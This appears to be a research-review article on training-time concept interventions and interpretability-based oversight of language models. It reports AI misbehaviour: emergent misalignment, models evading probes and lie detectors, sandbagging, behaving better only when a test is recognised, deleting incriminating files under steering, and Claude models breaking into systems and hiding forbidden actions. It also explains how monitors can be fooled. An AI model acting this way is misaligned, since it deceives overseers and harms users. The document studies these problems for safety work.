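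## Using concept interventions during training

Training on documents gives a developer little control over what changes inside the model. Intervening on a concept during training is a more targeted way to influence what the model learns. The correction becomes part of the model's weights, so the model doesn't need to be steered afterwards.

### SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person examines the features a classifier relies on and removes those irrelevant to the task. The test task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every example right from gender alone.

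The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. To find the features that mattered, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set each one to zero:

effect of removal ≈ −(feature's value) × (slope of the error with respect to that value)

If a feature has a value of 2 and a slope of −0.3, removing it would raise the error by an estimated 0.6. In practice, the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the feature's value. This method gave 67 features. The researchers read the passages that activated each one and the words it promoted, and judged 55 irrelevant, such as features that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.

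They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender; 50 per cent means the two were unrelated.

| Classifier | Profession right (%) | Matches gender (%) | Worst group right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Removed, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
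| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The further training used the same biased biographies, but because the gender features were gone, the classifier learned more about professions instead. It ended up about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data. This is strong evidence that the method worked on this task, but the task had only two classes, and the researchers knew in advance that gender was the problem.

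A later experiment supports the idea that the choice of concepts matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text. Blocking features related to artefacts in the records improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made the predictions worse.

### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

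Most later work on training-time interventions concerns *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training on wrong advice about health, law and other topics. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered "Rob a bank" when asked for quick ways to make money.

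To find out what had changed, they compared the activations of 2.1 million SAE features before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they labelled it "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm.

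Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that makes the training examples more probable. Those characters also behave maliciously in other ways, so the model becomes malicious more generally.

The feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose clearly when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health advice data or 75 per cent of the code data.

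OpenAI has since extended the search for features responsible for emergent misalignment. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses attribution to estimate how much each feature contributes to an answer. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features for a helpful assistant counteract the effect.

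### Removing a concept while the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. The developer picks the unwanted directions, removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and stops removing them once training ends. The removal works as it does in steering, but during training it also changes what the earlier layers learn. Training adjusts weights using the gradient g, which shows how changes to the activation would affect the error. On its way back to the earlier layers, the gradient passes through the same operation. For a direction d of length one, it becomes

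g′ = g − (g · d)d

If g is (2, 1) and d is (1, 0), the earlier layers receive (0, 1), so training doesn't directly push them to produce more of the concept. The later layers can't learn to use the concept because it is always absent. But the training examples still reward bad advice, so the model may learn to give such advice in some other way, ideally by learning only the narrow task.

A small experiment in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compared removing features during training with removing them at run time. The model had learned to reproduce what its training text warned against. Setting four related features to zero at run time left the rate of this behaviour at 88 per cent. Fine-tuning with the identified features held at zero reduced the rate to 0 per cent, with a modest loss in coding ability, but some of that improvement may come from the extra fine-tuning rather than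 from removing the features.

### Adding the unwanted concept instead

*Preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. This direction, called a *persona vector*, is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. To get examples of a trait such as evil, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combines 20 prompts with five wordings of an instruction to show the trait.

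Adding an "evil" vector during training can prevent a model from becoming evil because training changes the weights only as far as this helps the model fit the data. If the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change to produce it. The trait then disappears when the developer removes the vector after training.

Suppose the model's reading along the "evil" direction starts at 1, and a reading of 5 would fit the bad examples best. The table assumes training can freely adjust this reading.

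| During training | Reading at the end of training | Reading after the intervention stops |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | 5 |
| Remove the concept | 0 | 1 |
| Add 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Add 6 | 5 | −1 |

Adding 4 gives training no reason to change the weights for this trait. Adding 6 overshoots, so training compensates and the model ends up less evil than it started. Removing the concept also leaves the weights at 1, but the model then fits the bad examples less well, so training pushes it harder to fit them in other ways.

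### New facts and harmless data

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested preventative steering on a more ordinary problem. Teaching a model new facts may also make it more willing to invent things, because its earlier training supports neither the new facts nor the invented ones.

Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 recent facts, each in 20 wordings, raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6 to 93 per cent, but also made it hallucinate more. Both preventative and run-time steering could bring hallucination back to its original level. The model still got 79 per cent of the new facts right with preventative steering, compared with 37 per cent with run-time steering. Preventative steering also preserved its MMLU score, while run-time steering lowered it substantially. Preventative steering still reduced accuracy on the new facts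 by 14 percentage points, perhaps because the "hallucination" direction partly represents a willingness to state unfamiliar things.

The researchers also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data, which doesn't teach the model bad traits. In the example above, this is like data that a reading of 1 already fits, so any added vector is too much. As the example predicts, sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their normal levels to about zero. MMLU scores hardly changed, but the researchers didn't test for changes in social behaviour, such as whether the model had become needlessly disagreeable.

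### Blocking features, and training for longer

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise increases in chosen features instead of removing or adding anything. They found 20 SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment, then added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ · average of Σ max(0, z − z_base)²

Here z is a feature's value in the model being trained and z_base is its value in the original model. If z_base is 1, the penalty is 4 when z rises to 3 and zero when z falls to 0. For features that decrease as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

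In this test, the model had to keep giving the bad financial advice it was trained to give, without giving malicious answers on other topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, 40 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 per cent. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of the answers incoherent.

Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the bad advice was about other subjects. Across six subjects, a penalty between those two strengths removed 93 per cent of the misalignment. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4 per cent. In the researchers' own comparison, this was a better trade-off than preventative steering, run-time steering or keeping the whole model's output close to the original. Penalising random features had little or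 no effect.

However, misalignment gradually returned with more epochs (passes through the data), even under a strong penalty. Freezing the layers after the penalised one didn't prevent this. A repeat of the search found new features in the same layer that could steer the misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. The model had apparently learned other directions for much the same behaviour. A record listing 20 blocked features would still be accurate after the correction had stopped working.

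### Larger models

The largest model in these tests of preventative steering and blocking had only 8 billion parameters. The evidence from larger models is less direct. Wang and colleagues showed that persona features affect GPT-4o's behavior, but they did so by steering the model at run time rather than by blocking the features during training.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which made 40.7 per cent of its answers misaligned. Steering the model towards honesty at run time reduced this only to 21–24 per cent. But the honesty direction came from the model before the harmful fine-tuning and still had an effect afterwards, which is encouraging for training-time methods because they have to choose their directions in advance.

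Simpler remedies, such as stopping training early, may also be good enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 to write insecure code and saved copies during training. In the seven runs that led to misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task before becoming misaligned, so stopping early would have avoided most of the problem. According to the paper, CAFT offers a better trade-off but requires separate interpretability work for each model.

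Another remedy is further training on good examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this kind of remedy. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could pass the usual tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure-code data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

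Mixing good and bad examples from the start had the same weakness. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on ordinary prompts but 22.3 per cent on prompts with the coding format. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test CAFT or preventative steering, but a developer who uses either should check it with prompts like these.

### Does training against a signal make it less informative?

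A developer could also train a model directly against a probe that detects lying or harmful intent. As with Steerling's training, the objection is that the model might learn to avoid triggering the probe without behaving better. Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that such training could be very helpful for safety and that it would be a mistake not to research whether it is.

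Suppose a probe measures harmfulness along the direction (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4). Training against the probe can reduce its reading from 3 to 0 by moving the activation to (0, 4). If the later layers can produce the harmful answer from the second number, the behaviour stays the same but the probe no longer detects the harmfulness. A new probe could still detect it along (0, 1).

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this pattern in two models that complied with harmful requests. Training against a fixed probe reduced the probe's penalty to zero, but the models remained harmful. Harmful answers became much less common when the researchers updated the probe after every training step. The same method raised Qwen3 14B's honesty score from 47 to 63 per cent with one linear probe per layer, and to 75 per cent with several per layer.

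A low harmfulness score didn't always mean a good answer, because the probe penalises only what is unwanted. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text, and at most 1 per cent were explicit refusals.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models using simulated raters that preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector caught it. When training let models try out their own answers, some learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. Models trained this way became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if training kept them close enough to the original model. Models trained on fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25 per cent of the time when the detector's accuracy was realistic.

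Training against a probe can even preserve the signal better than training on text alone. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) trained Gemma 3 1B to prefer the less toxic of two answers, using either a text classifier or probes to choose between them, and then fitted new probes to the trained model. The last column gives the chance that a new probe scores a random toxic answer above a random harmless one; a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

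| Answers chosen by | Toxic answers (%) | Accuracy of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15 | 0.992 |

The model gave toxic answers 23 per cent of the time before training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to prefer answers based on their probe scores encourages it to keep representing toxicity. These results come from one run of a small model, so the differences may not replicate.

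*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives stronger evidence that the signal remains after training. On the same measure, new probes for harmfulness scored between 0.85 and 0.90 after training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. New probes for dishonesty scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models.

Together, these results suggest that a developer should expect a fixed probe to become less accurate during training but can often replace it. However, the researchers tested the new probes on labelled examples from the same collection they had used to fit them. The tests show that the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, and honest answers from lies told on instruction, but not that a probe would detect a lie the model had learned to hide during training. To fit a new probe for such lies, the developer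 would need examples of them, and therefore some other way to catch them.

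## Whether people can oversee models this way

Overseeing a model means repeating every step of a correction many times, and keeping each correction working while the developer trains the model further or replaces it. In its published audits, Anthropic uses named concepts mainly to notice faults and find their causes.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

People usually find a model's faults by testing it, which works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic had reason to doubt that it did. The company gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something wrong, such as delete incriminating files. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11 per cent. But more than 80 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's answers also included a remark that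 the scenario looked like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the researchers tried to find out how much of the good behaviour depended on it. They first looked for recognition that the model hadn't put into words, by exaggerating the differences between the two models:

amplified score = s_new + α(s_new − s_old)

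Here s_new and s_old are the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 give to a possible next token. If a token that begins a remark about tests scores 2 in Sonnet 4.5 and 1 in Sonnet 4, setting α = 1 raises its score to 3 in the amplified model. In one scenario, the amplified model's output mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5's had not, so Sonnet 4.5 may already have had a slight tendency to mention it.

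The researchers then collected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on such scenarios during training, and the researchers chose the other six less systematically. Each of the remaining four directions was the difference between the activations on two prompts, for instance "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one direction at a time, at every token, and repeated the tests. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, in per cent.

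| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with one direction suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a temptation | 0 | mostly 0 to 5, at most 8 to 9 | about 11 |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0 | up to a few | over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 0 | 0 | – |

On the 100 scenarios, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some made it misbehave. Subtracting ten random features at the same strength reduced these mentions less and caused no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the choice of direction mattered.

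In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works for a company and has been sharing confidential material with students. A compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record. It refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it deleted the files. This suggests the model had recognised the test without saying so. But it didn't discuss whether it should delete them, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic accepts that the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

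A direction could also combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because neither the prompts nor the passages that activate the features concern right and wrong. However, in 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version of the model, the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, even among answers that didn't mention a test. They explained only a small part of the variation.

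The researchers also suppressed these directions during longer simulated conversations, in which another model played the people and systems around Sonnet 4.5. In one, Sonnet 4.5 ran a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. Normally it wrote that this looked like a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" direction suppressed, it described the effects on the villagers as "a manageable trade-off". Bad behaviour increased because the model went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and Anthropic saw no sign of it pursuing harmful aims of its own.

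Anthropic concluded from the experiment that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests and some didn't. That is a safer conclusion than the one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which describes the experiment as revealing that the model was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. Eight or nine per cent was the highest figure from 14 directions on one set of scenarios, and nobody knows how completely any of those directions removed the model's recognition of tests or what else they disturbed. The true rate for a model that took these scenarios as real could be higher or lower.

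Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 to find out whether its test results could be trusted. The steering made the model behave worse rather than repairing it, and Anthropic concluded that the tests needed to be more realistic.

### Evaluation awareness in later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 with a wider range of tests and chose the steering strength more consistently. It scaled each direction to a quarter of the average activation length in the model's middle layer before subtracting it, which was roughly the strongest steering that didn't produce strange output.

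The results were harder to interpret. Suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations, but random features did the same to a lesser degree, so part of the effect came from steering itself. The tests on research sabotage and on framing someone for a crime showed no change. Blackmail rose slightly with some of the directions but not with random ones. On tests of flattery and of cooperation with deceiving users, several directions made the model worse, others made it better, and random features sometimes had effects of similar size. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness probably didn't severely affect these two tests.

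The researchers also checked whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. They suppressed evaluation awareness and refusal while the model answered questions about laboratory biology. If the model had been hiding its knowledge, its scores might have risen, but they didn't change significantly.

Models have since come to recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

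In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the tools connect the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

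cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap. A model that behaved better because of the test in 40 transcripts and worse in three would get the same score as one with the numbers reversed, although the first is far more worrying for anyone relying on the tests. Steering experiments could help to fill the gap, but Opus 4.5's results show that they may not give a clear answer.

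Researchers could check how well such steering works by using a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently when they are in an evaluation. Researchers can then suppress a model's evaluation awareness and compare its behaviour with what it does when it treats the situation as real. Anthropic used prompts from Hua and colleagues to compute some of its steering directions for Opus 4.5.

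### When written reasoning shows less

The easiest way to notice many of a model's faults is to read its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives two reasons to expect less from this method. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

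If a model needs ten written steps to plan a break-in to a computer system, a monitor has ten chances to catch it before the model acts. A monitor that reads only text can't detect the plan in advance if the model can do the same planning within its activations. As models do more of their planning this way, access to the activations becomes more valuable, even if the tools for reading them don't improve.

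During training, the same tools can reveal reasoning that a developer wouldn't want to reward. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of the model's activations that indicated reasoning about how its answers would be graded, which the model hadn't written down.

Nobody can check such descriptions directly, so the researchers looked at whether the descriptions varied as expected. Signs of evaluation awareness were more common for test transcripts than for real use, and became less common when the researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track evaluation awareness on average, but it doesn't show that any single description is right.

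### Finding the concept

Finding the cause of a known fault can take a lot of work. Reading all 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, at one minute each, would take a person nearly 300 working years, so in practice people read only the features that a ranking or label search brings up. Such a search can miss the right feature, and the dictionary may not contain it at all. Better tools reduce false leads. For example, Anthropic's J++ lens filters out spurious words and gives little weight to the kinds of activation that produce poor word lists.

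Another difficulty is that two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features, or dictionaries, as Adebayo (2024) points out in *Interpretable Intelligence*. If one team records that it turned down feature 5,210, a second team with its own dictionary may have no matching feature to inspect.

Neither the studies of people correcting concept bottleneck models nor the test of SHIFT shows how well a doctor or a safety reviewer would find the one relevant feature among thousands, with labels that may be wrong. Bogani and colleagues, for example, gave their participants only six concepts to look through. The SHIFT test came closer to this task, but its experts judged a few dozen features and already knew what was wrong with the model.

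AI agents could do the searching. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and asked them to find out what was wrong and why. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. Some succeeded without seeing the training data that had caused the problem, which matters because outside auditors seldom have such data. But the fault was deliberate, so the benchmark can't show how often agents would miss one that arose by accident.

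In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions helped researchers investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. In all five transcripts the researchers examined, each with a different language, the model represented the language well before writing in it.

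This led them to the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with untranslated answers. The concept "native Russian speaker" was most useful here as a clue to this fault in the data. Suppressing it instead would have required a similar correction for every other language, and might have made the model worse at recognising real Russian speakers.

An auditor can also compare a fine-tuned model with the original. Shone and Dunlap did this neuron by neuron to find which neurons were responsible for a newly trained behaviour. They tested the approach on models with hidden triggers, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found hidden behaviours from the weights, but the approach requires access to both versions of the model.

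### Choosing a change and verifying it

After finding a concept, someone still has to decide how much to change it. Anthropic's researchers set the strengths for Sonnet 4.5 by trial and error. They needed a weaker setting in long conversations than in single answers because the stronger one damaged the output. They wrote that more systematic ways of setting the strength and measuring damage would be important for trusting such experiments.

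Checking what a change does to a model takes more work than making the change. Steering with each of the 14 directions and ten random ones, plus leaving the model unsteered, gives 25 versions of Sonnet 4.5. A single test of one hypothesis, with 100 scenarios per version, therefore takes 2,500 answers.

Rare faults require far more. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each scenario, the chance that it passes n independent scenarios without misbehaving is

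P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.03 and n = 100, this is about 0.05, so a model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. A developer would need to test about 30,000 conversations to have the same chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000. Real test sets are less informative than this because their scenarios resemble one another.

Checking for side effects multiplies the number of cases again. A team that tested the 67 behaviours Ong and colleagues studied, at five strengths and with 100 answers for each combination, would have 33,500 answers to grade. One person reading an answer a minute would need about 14 working weeks. In practice, language models do most of this grading, and people have to check the graders. Forecasts of side effects can help people decide what to check first.

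Models can also sometimes detect and name a concept injected into their activations, so steering may itself alert a model that the situation is unusual.

### Keeping corrections in force

A correction may work well on its own and still interfere with another. A hundred corrections make 4,950 pairs, and testing every pair still wouldn't be enough. Three changes together can do damage that none of them does alone, as they did to the recipes in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, and there are 161,700 possible groups of three. A team would have to test the likely combinations and accept that it might miss others.

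Corrections can also become out of date when the model changes. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose more than it did in the final version, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Further training had changed how much directions with the same names affected the model. A team that relied on steering in a deployed model would therefore have to retest each correction after every training run, and find the directions again for an entirely new model.

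Retraining avoids some of this work, and AI can increasingly do the retraining. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models without a person directing each step. In all ten cases, it found fixes that improved benchmark scores without reducing the models' capabilities.

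If an AI system can work through a list of faults by training, a person adjusting one feature at a time can't match its speed. But these repairs are judged by benchmarks, and a model can improve on a benchmark by learning to recognise it. Internal concepts may therefore be more useful for checking automated repairs than for making them. After a repair, a reviewer could suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated and see whether the improvement remained.

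### What developers are working towards

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues thought this goal was still far out of reach, but partial understanding had already been useful. They now choose a safety problem, define a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering or reading the model's written reasoning. They develop more complicated methods only when these fail.

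Nanda and colleagues were influenced in this decision by their experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, then realised they didn't know how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. They learned more by testing SAEs on real tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

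In the discussion of the post, one critic of this approach argued that major breakthroughs seldom begin with a plan for their use, and that asking for one steers people away from them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who judge interpretability only by whether it beats simpler methods lose the work that produces understanding. It counts natural language autoencoders as a failure by both standards, because the descriptions can include made-up details and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced them. That seems too harsh given the language-switching case, where an imperfect description led researchers to a fault they could confirm in the data. But it is a fair warning about using the descriptions as an alarm, since nobody would investigate every alert that way.

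Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey explains that the team's long-term aim had been to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. It now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude models had broken into real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools that translate activations into text now support some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

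Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, thinks both teams are studying the wrong kind of model. Adebayo, its chief executive, compares explaining an ordinary model after training to "reading tea leaves". In one demonstration, researchers partly broke an image classifier by randomising its last layer, then applied 15 methods meant to highlight which parts of a picture affected the answer. The highlights still looked plausible. Adebayo argues that ordinary training leaves a model free to represent the same concept in several ways, so a tool applied afterwards can't identify which one matters. He therefore thinks developers should impose an organisation on the model's concepts during training.

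The demonstration is a good reason to distrust explanations that merely look right. It is a weaker argument against experiments that change a concept and measure the effect, because those can fail visibly, as some of the steering on Opus 4.5 did. Building concepts into the model would make them easier to find, at least the ones on the list, but reviewers would still have to verify each change. Few of Steerling's named concepts concern alignment, so many of the faults that worry safety researchers have no corresponding concept to correct.

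The non-profit research lab Transluce proposes to train a model to answer questions about other models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes turning each question into a short program that runs an experiment. To look for sandbagging, for example, the program generates 20 tasks of a given kind, gives them to the model being tested with and without a notice that this is a safety evaluation, and has a judge rate the answers from 0 to 10. If the average is 7.8 without the notice and 6.0 with it, the gap of 1.8 exceeds the example's threshold of 1.5. The oversight model has to find kinds of task for which the gap is above the threshold.

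Other programs could steer the model, fine-tune it or read its activations. Transluce would run a great many of these programs and train the oversight model to predict any one result from the others. It would then train the oversight model on harder problems with checkable answers, and finally on questions in ordinary language. Anyone who asks a question would receive the program along with the answer, and could run the program to check the answer.

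The person would then judge whether a program measures what she asked, instead of whether a feature's label is accurate. Running a program always gives its true result, so Steinhardt says that the training data can never be "wrong", but the program may still be a poor measure of the question. For example, a model could do worse after the notice because the extra text distracts it, or it could recognise the tasks as a test without any notice and do badly both times, leaving no gap to find. Transluce plans to scale up in stages and check at each one whether the approach is working.
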